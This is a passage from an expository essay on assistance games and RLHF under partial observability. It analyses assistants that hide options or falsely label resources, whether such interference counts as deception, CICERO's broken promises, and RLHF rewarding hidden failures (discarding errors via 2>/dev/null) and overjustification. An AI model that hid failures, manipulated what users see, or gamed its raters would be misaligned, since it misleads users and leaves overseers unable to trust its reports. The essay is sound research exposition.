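In an appendix, Emmons and colleagues extend the example to a single decision with any number of options and any signal. Without the signal, option $a$ has expected value $y_{0,a}$. Signal $s$ arrives with probability $p_s$ and changes the expected value to $y_{s,a}$. Each option's expected value must stay the same when averaged over the possible signals, so $\sum_s p_s\, y_{s,a}=y_{0,a}$.

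For small β, the signal never does harm. At β = 0 the person chooses at random and earns the same with or without it. As β rises from 0, her payoff grows at a rate equal to the variance of the option values, a measure of their spread. With the signal, the rate is the average of the variances under the different signals. Without it, the rate is the variance of the options' values averaged over the signals, which can't be larger because averaging evens out differences. In the example, the summary gives values of 4 and 0, with variance 4. The manual gives either 7 and 0 or 1 and 0, with variances of 12.25 and 0.25, which average 6.25. So at β = 0.01 she earns about 2.040 with the summary and 2.062 with the manual.

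If a signal can change which option is best, a sufficiently reliable person (one with large enough β) does better with it. The summary is such a signal, since a person who read nothing would see two flags each worth 2 on average and earn 2 whatever her β. But if the same option is best whatever the signal turns out to be, the signal tells her only *how much* better that option is, and a sufficiently reliable person does worse with it.

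The proof depends on the smallest gap. When β is large, a gap of $d$ leads to an average loss of about $d\,e^{-\beta d}$, which falls so fast with $d$ that the smallest gap accounts for almost all the loss. A signal about the size of a gap must sometimes shrink it, because the gap without the signal is the average of the gaps with it. In the example, the average loss is about $\tfrac12 e^{-\beta}$ with the manual and about $4e^{-4\beta}$ with the summary. The ratio of the first to the second is about $e^{3\beta}/8$, which grows without limit as β increases.

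Proposition E.2, the printed statement of this result, has its inequality reversed. It states that for large β the expected utility without the signal is *at most* that with the signal, but the proof is meant to show that the gain from the signal is negative, as stated in the text before the proposition. A negative gain also matches the example, where expected utility at β = 2 is 3.999 with the summary and 3.940 with the manual. The proposition also states that the inequality is strict whenever the signal changes the value of some option, which is slightly too strong. If she learns that both flags are worth 3 more than she thought, no gap in value between options changes, and neither do her choices.

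### Whether the errors are losses

The three derivations of the Boltzmann rule lead to the same choices but differ on whether picking the worse flag is a mistake. Emmons and colleagues count it as a pure loss in their game. On the limited-effort account, the effort saved partly offsets the loss, because a person who learns that the gap is only 1 sensibly doesn't give the choice much thought.

The effort can be added to the calculation. With κ = 1 and a habit of picking either flag equally often, the effort of choosing is about 0.603 with the summary and 0.398 on average with the manual. Subtracting it from the rewards leaves

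| | Reward | Effort | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 3.928 | 0.603 | 3.325 |
| Manual | 3.862 | 0.398 | 3.464 |

The manual is now better than the summary. The summary made her work harder on a trivial choice, which added 0.066 in reward, but the extra work outweighed that gain.

This is true of any signal and any κ. The highest net value she can reach is

$$\frac1\kappa\log\sum_a q(a)\,e^{\kappa U(a)},$$

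which curves upward in the values $U(a)$. Averaging the values over several signals can therefore never raise it, so more information never makes her worse off once her effort counts.

McFadden's approach leads to the same conclusion if the random amounts represent parts of the person's taste that an observer cannot see. She then always takes the option she likes best, and the same expression gives her average satisfaction, apart from a constant. Proposition 6.3 needs the remaining interpretation, in which the randomness is a mistake that she would regret and that saves her nothing. Some mistakes are like this, such as typing the wrong flag, but an assistant that sees only her choices can't tell a mistake from a reasonable decision not to bother.

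### Five products, some of them hidden

Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the human's unreliability and the assistant's private information both matter. A person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two attributes, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The person sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of zero to five of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, from zero to four. The person then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the attribute she sees. Emmons and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 100 and ran 30,000 simulated trials for each setting.

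They prove that the assistant should hide the products with the lowest second attributes, treating any second attribute it can't see as 0.5. Since the assistant knows nothing about the first attribute, it considers the human equally likely to pick any remaining product, so it can only help by raising the average second attribute of those products.

This splits the expected payoff into two parts, so the extremes can be calculated exactly. The first part is the average first attribute of the product she picks. It is 0.5 for a random chooser and $n/(n+1)$ for a person who always picks the highest visible value among $n$ products. That second average falls from 0.833 with five products to 0.5 with one.

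The second part is the average second attribute of the remaining products. Suppose the assistant sees two of these attributes. If it hides nothing, the average is 0.5. If it hides one product, it removes the lowest of two random values and three values of 0.5, and the lowest is on average

$$\int_0^{0.5}(1-t)^2\,dt\approx 0.292.$$

The other four then average (2.5 − 0.292)/4 ≈ 0.552. If it hides more, the cases to consider are that both observed values are above 0.5 (a quarter of the time), one is (half the time), or neither is. The averages come to 0.583, 0.625 and 0.708. Adding the two parts gives these payoffs:

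| Products hidden | Random chooser | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.052 | 1.352 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.292 |
| 4 | 1.208 | 1.208 |

The assistant should hide four products from a random chooser, which amounts to choosing for her. With a perfect chooser it should hide only one, and the gain is small, because each product it removes might be the one with the best first attribute. This matches the simulation results Emmons and colleagues report, in which hiding as much as possible is best at β = 0.01 and hiding too much does more harm as β rises. With 30,000 trials the sampling error is about 0.002, so even the small gain from hiding one product is clearly larger than the error.

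More private information leads to more hiding. If the assistant sees the second attributes of all five products, the best $n$ of them average $(11-n)/12$, and a human who chooses perfectly gets the highest payoff, 1.417, when the assistant hides two or three products. If the assistant sees none of the second attributes, hiding products only takes choices away from her.

Having to hide a fixed number of products limits the assistant, though. If the assistant sees the second attribute of one product, always hiding one product gives a perfect chooser a payoff of 1.331, slightly less than hiding none. Hiding that product only when its second attribute is below one third would raise the payoff to 1.344. A more flexible assistant would therefore interfere in some cases where the simulation shows no benefit from it.

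### Removing options and merging signals

The most erratic person gains the most from hiding in the product game but loses from it in the manual-page example. In the product game, hiding removes options, so a person who picks at random picks from a better set, which in the extreme contains only one product. In the manual-page example, both flags remain available whichever page she reads. The assistant can only merge two signals into one, and a person who gives almost no weight to values earns about 2 either way.

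Removing an option can help any Boltzmann-rational person, because she chooses each bad option some of the time. At β = 1, a person choosing between options worth 1 and 0 earns 0.73 on average. Adding another option worth 0 reduces this to 0.58, although a person who always chose the best option would earn 1 in both cases.

The product game is limited evidence about human error because its assistant never sees the attribute that the human sees. If it did, it could hide the products the human would regret choosing. Leaving only the product with the best first attribute would raise a random chooser's payoff from 1 to 1.333, even if the assistant knew nothing about the second attribute. In the version that Emmons and colleagues simulated, hiding is useful only for passing on what the assistant knows, and the human's unreliability determines how useful that is. The simulation therefore doesn't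 test Proposition 6.3, in which hiding helps even though the assistant has nothing to pass on.

### What experiments on people have found

Emmons and colleagues did not test any of this on people, and they list human experiments and other models of choice as future work. Psychologists and marketing researchers have long studied the related question of whether people make worse choices when they have more options.

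The best-known result comes from Iyengar and Lepper's 2000 jam study. In that study, 30% of the shoppers offered 6 jams bought one, but only 3% of those offered 24 did (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010, *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*).

A Boltzmann-rational shopper with a fixed β would not buy less often when offered more jams. Under Luce's assumption, adding a jam doesn't change the odds between the other jams and buying nothing, so the total chance of buying something can only rise. If 6 jams lead to a purchase 30% of the time, the odds of buying are 3 to 7. With 24 equally attractive jams, the odds would be 12 to 7, a purchase rate of 63%. So if the jam result is typical, too much choice does hurt people, but not for the reason in the model.

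Researchers disagree about whether choice overload is typical. Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants, and found an average effect of virtually zero. Some studies found strong overload and others found that people did better with more options, but the analysis found no condition sufficient to produce overload reliably.

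Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 participants and found more support for the overload effect. The effect was significant once they accounted for four factors that influence whether a large selection does harm: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the decision is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve.

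The two analyses are compatible if overload occurs under some conditions and reverses under others, so that the effects cancel out on average. A general policy of showing less therefore has little support. Before hiding information, an assistant would need to know whether the person is unsure of what she wants and faces a hard comparison.

Most of this research also measures outcomes other than the reward in the model by Emmons and colleagues. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* (2024), a review, describes overload as well replicated and lists its consequences as putting off the decision, switching, regret, and lower satisfaction and confidence. In the model, the person always chooses, and her only possible mistake is picking an option worth less to her than another. Someone who walks away from 24 jams without buying any may be tired of comparing them, or she may have correctly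 decided that she doesn't need jam.

Evidence on how randomly people choose is closer to the model. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) cites several experiments in which people's choices became more random as the number of options grew. It mentions divisive normalization as a possible explanation. In this theory, the brain scales the value of each option by the values of the others on offer, so a larger set would shrink the differences a person perceives, as if β had fallen. In the product game, β stays the same however many products remain. If real people become more reliable when they have fewer options, the simulation understates the benefit of hiding some.

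But hiding nearly every product, the best policy for a random chooser in the product game, may backfire with people who are free to refuse. In an experiment on mental health self-care, *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* (2025), participants who could choose from 4 or 16 exercises appeared more likely to do one than participants who were offered only one, and they were more satisfied with their decision. The product game doesn't model this effect, because its human has to take the last product left.

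Making a decision easier doesn't always help either. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* (2026), which draws on brain measurements and eye tracking, reports that lowering the mental effort a choice required did not relieve the overload, and interprets this as people conserving effort. If so, a person given a shorter page may think less, whereas the Boltzmann-rational reader of the summary thinks harder than she would have with the manual.

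Zhu and colleagues cite findings from settings closer to the model's. People who program with AI help can struggle with proposals that are too complex, and too much information from an AI can make decisions worse. These findings support the general worry that a helpful assistant can overwhelm its user. They aren't specific evidence for the mechanism in Proposition 6.3, because a long or complex proposal takes time to read and is easy to misunderstand, whatever is at stake.

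The jam experiments vary the number of options, whereas the manual-page example varies only what the person knows about the same two options. A direct test would tell everyone which of two options is better and tell only half of them by how much. The model predicts that people who learn that the difference is small will pick the worse option more often. It also predicts that, if people choose reliably enough, these errors will outweigh the gains from learning that the difference is large. Asking participants afterwards whether they regretted the small errors would help to show whether hiding the difference would help them.

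## Whether helpful interference is deception

Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" rather than "deception" when an assistant removes versions from a list or presents a CPU node as a GPU node, though both actions seem deceptive. Their reason is that a human who knows how the assistant behaves may end up less certain, but her beliefs stay calibrated, meaning that the probabilities she assigns match how often things turn out to be true.

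### The argument from calibrated beliefs

The argument has four steps:

1. The human knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy.
2. She uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state of the world is, given what she has observed.
3. Her beliefs are therefore calibrated, even if the assistant interferes.
4. An assistant that leaves her beliefs calibrated does not deceive her.

Emmons and colleagues prove that the third step follows from the first two (Proposition 2.2 and Remark 2.4). They take the fourth for granted.

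The proof treats the assistant as part of the human's environment, so that she faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state of this POMDP contains every state the world has passed through, everything the assistant has observed, and the assistant's last action. The probability of moving to a new hidden state is

$$\pi^A(a^A_t\mid o^A_{1:t})\;T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a^H_t,a^A_t)\;O^A(o^A_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1},a^H_t,a^A_t).$$

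The factors are the chance that the assistant takes this action given what it has seen, the chance that the world then moves to this state, and the chance that the assistant makes this observation in that state. Standard POMDP methods then give the human the probability of each state. An interfering action needs no special treatment, because she knows its probability just as she does for any other action.

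The printed construction has a small gap because it uses the probability of the human's observation without conditioning on what the assistant observed at the same moment. If both read the same unreliable log, she would wrongly allow for the assistant having read a different message. The construction should instead use the probability of her observation given the assistant's.

Two extensions relax what the first step requires. If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, it is enough for the human to know the starting policy and the rule by which it changes (Proposition 2.3). If she doesn't know the policy, a calibrated prior over the possible policies is enough (Remark 2.5).

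In the CUDA example with logging off, the human puts the chance that the installation worked at 50%, and half of the installations do work. If the assistant instead wrote "success" in the log every time, whatever happened, and she knew this, she would ignore the message and still believe 50%. On this argument, a forged log is no more deceptive than a blank one. The proof also allows the assistant any reward function, so even a swindler would leave her beliefs just as well calibrated if she knew his methods in full. The argument therefore doesn't defend helpful interference in particular, and how much it shows depends on whether a real person could know as much about the assistant as it assumes.

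The human needs to know a lot. In a world with two states, an assistant with two actions, and yes-or-no observations, the hidden state she has to track after ten steps has $2^{11}\times 2^{10}\times 2$, or about 4.2 million, possible values. If the assistant runs on a large neural network, nobody can give her its policy in a form she could use.

### Someone who takes the list at face value

In the version-list example, the assistant's plan also works for a human who takes the list at face value, which Emmons and colleagues present as a strength. But such a person has never thought about the assistant's policy, so the first step of their argument doesn't apply to her.

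In the game with two versions, a naive human who sees only version 1 on the list concludes that version 2 is unavailable. Three equally likely states lead to this list, and in one of them version 2 is available but incompatible, so she is wrong one time in three. A human who knew the rule would put the chance that version 2 is available at one third, not zero.

With ten versions, the assistant hides at least one available version in about 94% of the possible states, and about 2.5 versions on average, so the human is almost always wrong about something. Her false beliefs do no harm in the game because it ends once she has installed a version. Outside the game, she might tell a colleague that a version no longer exists, or give up on a project that needs it.

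A prior over policies helps less than it seems to. Suppose she knows that half of all assistants filter and the other half show everything. On seeing only version 1, she should put the chance that version 2 is available at

$$\frac{1/7}{3/7+2/7}=\frac15.$$

This figure is right on average over all assistants, but it should be one third for people whose assistants filter and zero for everyone else. She would also need good evidence for the "half".

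### Definitions that need no intention

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Because philosophers dispute whether AI systems have beliefs or goals, the definition requires only a regular pattern of false beliefs that serves some other end. The filter meets this definition if the human takes the list at face value, because it works the same way every time, leaves her with false beliefs, and is meant to make the installation succeed. If she knows the rule, she isn't deceived, because she has no false beliefs.

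Park and colleagues also ask whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human, and the answer is less clear. A colleague who passes on only the versions that work is doing her a favour. But if she had asked which versions exist, he would have misled her, and her command does ask for the available versions.

A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), covers systems that induce false beliefs to secure "self-beneficial outcomes". The filter hardly fits that description, because anything the assistant gains, the human gains too.

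### Definitions based on intention

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a stricter definition that Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed the same year. A system deceives a person about some claim if it intentionally causes her decision, she falsely believes the claim, and the system does not believe it. Belief is defined by behaviour, so she believes a claim if she acts as though she had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had she observed it to be false. Roughly, the system intends an outcome if another policy would serve it at least as well once that outcome was guaranteed anyway.

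Suppose a naive human always installs version 1 if she sees it on the list. If both versions are available and only version 1 works, the assistant hides version 2 and she installs version 1. She would have done the same if she had known about version 2, so by this test she has no belief about it and the assistant has not deceived her. If only version 2 works, the assistant hides version 1 and she installs version 2. She would have chosen version 1 if she had known it was available, so the assistant has deceived her. This is the one state in seven in which the full list would have led her to the wrong version. For a naive human, hiding a version therefore counts as deception exactly when it helps her. With ten versions, this happens about 47% of the time.

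The same definition undermines the last step of the argument from calibration. Sahbane and colleagues describe a war game in which a defender is strong with probability 0.9. An enemy wants to attack only a weak defender and sees whether the defender stands or retreats. In equilibrium, the defender always stands, and the enemy attacks only if the defender retreats. The enemy knows this policy and correctly believes that a standing defender is strong 90% of the time. But when the defender is weak, the enemy still acts as though the defender were strong, which Sahbane and colleagues count as deception.

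The economist Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, also holds that a person with accurate beliefs about a sender's strategy can still be deceived by it. He informally defines a message as deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. He distinguishes deception from damage, which occurs if another action by the sender would have led the receiver to a better decision. By these definitions, the filter deceives a naive human without damaging her. When both versions are available and only version 1 works, the full list would lead her to give that state a probability of one third. The filtered list leads her to rule that state out, but she still chooses the right version.

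The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* presents the opposite view, using the example of a predator that copies its prey's mating signal. Once the prey has learned to discount the signal, it no longer updates in the wrong direction, and some philosophers accept that the signal is then not deceptive. Emmons and colleagues in effect agree with those philosophers. The disagreement is about whether to judge deception over the long run, where a calibrated person is right as often as she expects, or on each occasion, where she may still act on something false.

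### Lying, deceiving and keeping someone in the dark

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) separates lying from deceiving. On the traditional account, to lie is to make a statement you believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. Omitting something is not a lie on this account because it is not a statement. A "GPU" label on a CPU node is a lie if the assistant means the human to believe it. A shortened list is harder to classify because each entry is true, but if the human and the assistant both understand the list to be complete, it amounts to a false statement about the versions it omits.

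On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, with or without making a statement. The filter falls outside this definition because, in the formal version of the example, the assistant sees which versions are compatible but not which are available. When it removes an incompatible version, there is an even chance that the version was never on the list, so the assistant doesn't know that her belief about it will be false. If it removes five, though, the chance that all five were unavailable is only 1 in 32, so it can be almost sure that she will believe something false without knowing what. The encyclopedia also gives a looser definition, under which it is enough that the deceiver doesn't believe the claim.

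The assistant may also lack the intention that deception requires. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines the outcomes an agent intentionally causes as those that were its reason for choosing its policy. The filter works equally well on a human who knows the rule and believes nothing false, so the false belief is a side effect. The false choice between nodes is different, because it works only if the human thinks the label may be true.

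The summary that replaces the manual page causes no false belief, since she knows it does not give the exact values. Philosophers disagree about such cases. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count preventing someone from learning a truth, such as by hiding a section of the newspaper, as "negative deception". The encyclopedia also gives the opposing view that the person kept from the truth is only "in the dark". *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, a university teaching page, quotes an intermediate position, that withholding information is deception if it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

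| What the assistant does | Park and colleagues | Sahbane and colleagues | Traditional definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters the list; she takes it at face value | Deception | Deception when it changes her choice | Not deception |
| Filters the list; she knows the rule | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception |
| Puts a false label on a node; she believes it | Deception | Deception when it changes her choice | Deception |
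| Puts a false label on a node; she knows that half the "GPU" labels are false | Not deception | Deception when it changes her choice | Not deception |
| Shows the summary | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception |

The false label is still deceptive under one definition even when she knows the rule. She follows the label because it may be true, so when it is false she acts as though it were true, although her belief that it has a 50% chance of being true is calibrated.

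### Good and bad motives behind the same list

The human cannot tell from any of these verdicts whether the assistant is trying to help her, because the formal definitions of interference leave out the assistant's reason for hiding information.

Suppose a second assistant earns a commission on version 7. Like the helpful one, it removes the incompatible versions, but if version 7 is usable, it removes every other version too. Every installation still works. The helpful filter can produce each of these lists, so no single list is enough to tell the two assistants apart. Someone who kept records might notice that version 7 is installed about 26% of the time, compared with 10% when the human picks at random from a helpful list. Both assistants earn the highest possible reward in the game, because its reward function doesn't distinguish between working versions. If the human cares which working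 version she gets, only the second assistant harms her.

Emmons and colleagues accept that real assistants may interfere for a mix of good and bad reasons, and they hope their theory will help tell these reasons apart. The theory can show when an assistant with good motives would interfere, but not whether a particular assistant has those motives.

The results on partially observable assistance games assume that the assistant shares the human's reward, which nobody can currently verify for a real AI system. A developer's intentions are weak evidence that it does. Meta trained CICERO, its system for the board game *Diplomacy*, to be largely honest. But Park and colleagues found in the game records that CICERO had agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised England that it would defend England there.

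In the game with ten versions, a human who sees the full list succeeds 53% of the time whatever the assistant wants, because the assistant has no influence. If the assistant filters the list and shares her goals, she succeeds every time. If it wants her to fail, it can remove every working version, and she never succeeds. Letting it interfere this way is worthwhile only if the chance that it shares her goals is above 53%.

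The human needs to trust the assistant much more when its interference helps her only a little. At β = 1, she earns about 0.066 more with the summary than with the manual. If a hostile assistant could write a summary that named the wrong flag, she would earn 0.07 instead of 3.86. She would therefore have to be more than 98% sure the assistant wasn't hostile before she preferred its summaries.

### Telling the user and letting her override

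Assistants could be trained not to deceive at all, but in the version-list game this lowers the success rate. Sahbane and colleagues test a "shield", which checks policies during training and substitutes a safe one for any that deceives. With a naive human who picks the first version listed, a shield that checked every version would rule out the filter and leave success at 53%. They also test a method that trains the system as if it could not influence the human's decision. In this game, that method would give the assistant no reason to prefer one list to another, since it can help only by influencing that decision.

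Emmons and colleagues suggest instead that future systems could be open about when they interfere and let users override it. This works well for the version list. A fixed notice that the list leaves out incompatible versions tells the naive human the rule she didn't know. When she sees only version 1, she can now work out that version 2 has a one-third chance of being available. The installation still succeeds every time, because the plan never depended on her false belief. For an assistant that shares her goals, the only downside of the notice is the moment she spends reading it.

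The notice "Some entries may be missing" would correct her certainty that nothing is missing, but she would still not know why the entries were missing or whether she should want them. For her beliefs to be calibrated, the notice has to state the rule for hiding entries, and she has to read, understand and trust it. A false notice would leave her worse informed than no notice.

An override gives the human more information if she can see both the shortened list and the full list. In the two-version game, comparing them shows her which available versions are incompatible and reduces her remaining uncertainty about the state to 0.57 bits, compared with 0.86 bits with the best single list. But the override protects her only if the full list reaches her through a channel the assistant doesn't control. Otherwise, an assistant that would shorten the first list could shorten the second too.

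Disclosure works less well for the false choice between nodes. The false choice still helps if the assistant tells her only that half its "GPU" labels are false. But if it tells her which label is false before she chooses, the expected total falls from 10.5 to 6, which removes the benefit. Telling her afterwards would correct her belief about the node, but too late to affect her choice.

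## Training on feedback from people who see only part of the result

The argument that interference leaves a person's beliefs calibrated assumes that she knows the assistant's policy. The people who rate AI systems during training don't know the policy, and it changes as they train the system. Developers commonly train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a system learns to produce behaviour that human raters prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what RLHF rewards when the raters see only part of what the system did. They proved that when RLHF doesn't lead to the best policy, it rewards the system for looking better than it is, for giving up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, or for both.

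### When the raters see everything

In a simple form of RLHF, a rater compares two runs of the system and picks the one she prefers. A run $\vec s$ is the sequence of states $s_0,\dots,s_T$ that the world passes through. A learning program uses many such choices to estimate how much each run is worth to her, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy that scores best on that estimate. The true value of a run to her is its *return*,

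$$G(\vec s)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R(s_t).$$

The standard theory assumes that the rater is Boltzmann-rational, so she prefers run $\vec s$ to run $\vec s\,'$ with probability

$$P(\vec s\succ\vec s\,')=\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\vec s)-G(\vec s\,'))\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that these probabilities, taken together, determine the return of every run up to one added constant. The reason is that σ can be inverted:

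$$G(\vec s)-G(\vec s\,')=\frac1\beta\log\frac{P(\vec s\succ\vec s\,')}{P(\vec s\,'\succ\vec s)}.$$

How often she prefers one run to another therefore shows how much more she values it. Comparing every run with one fixed reference run gives each run's return minus the reference's return. Subtracting this constant shifts every policy's score equally, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

The rater's mistakes are useful here because someone who always picked the better run would reveal only the order of the runs, which isn't enough to compare a sure outcome with a gamble. The result requires unlimited data and a rater who sees the whole run.

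### Judging a run by what shows

Now let the rater see only observations $\vec o$, such as a log file. Lang and colleagues assume that she forms a belief $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$ about which run produced them. She values the log at the average return under that belief and then makes Boltzmann-rational choices between logs. The learning program, however, still assumes that she saw everything. If each run always produces the same observations $\vec O(\vec s)$, inverting σ gives the program

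$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s\,'}B\big(\vec s\,'\mid \vec O(\vec s)\big)\,G(\vec s\,'),$$

again up to a constant. This is the run's *apparent return*, the value it seems to have to someone who sees only the log. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average true return of a policy π and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for its average apparent return. With unlimited data, RLHF then produces a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $J$.

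The inversion works only if a run always produces the same log. If one run can produce several logs, the program gets an average of choice probabilities, and the logarithm of an average generally differs from the average of the logarithms.

The belief $B$ can be any set of probabilities, so the rater need not reason well. But $B$ depends only on what she sees, not on which policy produced the run. Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality an optimistic assumption and expect problems with real raters to be at least as bad. Their analysis also covers direct preference optimisation, a common variant that trains the system on the rater's choices without a separate reward model.

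### Two ways to fail

A run's *overestimation error* and *underestimation error* measure how far the rater's valuation is too high or too low:

$$E^+(\vec s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)-G(\vec s)\big),\qquad E^-(\vec s)=\max\big(0,\;G(\vec s)-G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)\big).$$

Averaging them over a policy's runs gives $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy.

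- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher apparent return.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and a lower true return.

They base the first definition on Park and colleagues' account of deception. The second is named after a finding in psychology that people can come to depend on outside rewards for work they once did willingly. Their example is a PhD student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they have wasted the meeting.

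The main theorem is that whenever RLHF goes wrong in this setting, at least one of these failures has occurred. Let $\pi^*$ be a truly best policy and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ a best-looking one, and assume that neither policy is both truly best and best-looking.

For any single run, at most one of the two errors is above zero, and their difference is exactly the gap between apparent and true return. Averaging over runs gives, for every policy,

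$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

By assumption, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}})>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)$ and $J(\pi^*)>J(\pi_{\text{obs}})$. Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives

$$\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}})-J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]-\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*)\big]>0,$$

and the identity turns this into

$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\bar E^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\bar E^-(\pi^*)-\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]>0.$$

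Compared with the best policy, the trained policy must be more overrated, less underrated, or both. If it is more overrated, it also looks better to the human evaluators, which is called deceptive inflation. If it is less underrated, it also performs worse in reality, which is called overjustification.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound. The rating error $J_{\text{obs}}-J$ must be larger for the trained policy than for the best one by at least the true return lost in training. So if ratings of any policy are off by at most $e$ on average, training can lose at most $2e$ in true return. The theorem itself does not give the size of the loss, so a system that shows one of these failures may be only slightly worse than the best one.

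### An installation that fails without an error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an installation task, whose payoffs differ from those in the earlier logging example. A system installs Nvidia drivers, which is worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA. The attempt succeeds with probability $p$. A success is worth 10 and a failure is worth −5. The system can also add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages, so a success still appears in the log but a failure does not. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure is worth $-5 - r$.

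If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the system either stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failure. Let $p_H$ be the probability the human gives to a hidden failure when she sees such a log.

| After installing the drivers, the system | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | $1$ | $1-p_H(5+r)$ |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | $15p-4$ | $15p-4$ |
| Installs CUDA and discards errors | $15p-4-(1-p)r$ | $15p-4+(1-p)\big(5-p_H(5+r)\big)$ |

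When $p$ is above one third, the best policy is to install CUDA and log errors. But discarding errors looks better to the rater whenever

$$p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

When $p=0.5$, $r=1$ and $p_H=0.5$, logging errors is worth 3.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Discarding them is worth 3, but she values it at 4.5, so RLHF trains the system to discard them. She overestimates by 1.5 on average because half of the installations fail and she values each hidden failure at −2 instead of −5. RLHF would train the system to log errors if she were more than 83% sure that a log that doesn't mention CUDA conceals a failure. If she disliked hidden failures more, with $r=5$, she would only need to be more than 50% sure.

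At exactly 83% the two policies look equally good, and neither is ever underrated, so training could produce the worse one without it meeting either definition. The theorem in the paper's main text excludes such ties. A restatement in the appendix does not, and is false in this case.

A rater's suspicion also causes a problem when the installation is unlikely to succeed. With $p=0.1$ and $r=1$, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, with a return of 1. But if the rater is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure, they value stopping at −4.4, discarding errors at −2.86 and logging errors at −2.5. Training therefore produces a system that attempts the installation and logs errors, even though the installation fails nine times in ten, to show the rater that it isn't hiding a failure. This is overjustification, which here removes an underestimate of 5.4 but lowers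 the true return by 3.5.

A trusting rater does no better. At $p_H=0.1$, the rater values stopping at 0.4 and discarding errors at 1.46, although discarding errors is really worth −3.4. When $p$ is between zero and one third, RLHF does not find the right policy, whatever the rater believes. Discarding errors always looks better than stopping, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while discarding errors produces it only when the installation fails and otherwise produces a visible success.

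The rater may also be unsure about something the system didn't cause. In another of the paper's examples, with numbers filled in, a run starts in either a bad state worth −3 or a good state worth 1, which look the same to the rater. From the good state, the system moves to a neutral state worth 0. From the bad state, it can go straight to the neutral state or pass through the good state first, which adds 0.9 after discounting. But this detour takes one step longer, so the rater can tell that the run began badly. When the system goes straight to the neutral state, the run looks exactly like one that began well. If she thinks the two starts are equally likely, she values that run at −1 and the detour at −2.1. Training on her ratings would therefore teach the system to skip the detour, losing 0.9 in value to hide the bad start.

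### A success that nobody wants to read about

The second installation task concerns logs that are too long. The system installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. After the Python step, the reward is 5 if NumPy installs successfully and −1 if the installation fails. By default, the installer prints something only if it fails. With the `--verbose` option, it also prints a long report when it succeeds. The rater dislikes reading this report, so the reward for success drops to $5-r$. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, she assigns probability $p_D$ to the system having installed it silently and $1-p_D$ to it never having tried.

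With $p=0.5$ and $r=1$, the returns are:

| After installing Python, the system | True return | Apparent, $p_D=0.9$ | Apparent, $p_D=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs NumPy by default | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with the long report | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting rater gives a system that does nothing more credit than one that does the work. The sceptical rater gets long reports that she doesn't want. The switch comes at

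$$p_D=\tfrac15\big(p(6-r)-1\big),$$

which is 0.3 with these numbers. The default installation is best, but RLHF never produces it at any $p_D$ unless success is certain. When the installation succeeds, its log is the same as the log of a system that stopped, and when it fails, the log is worse.

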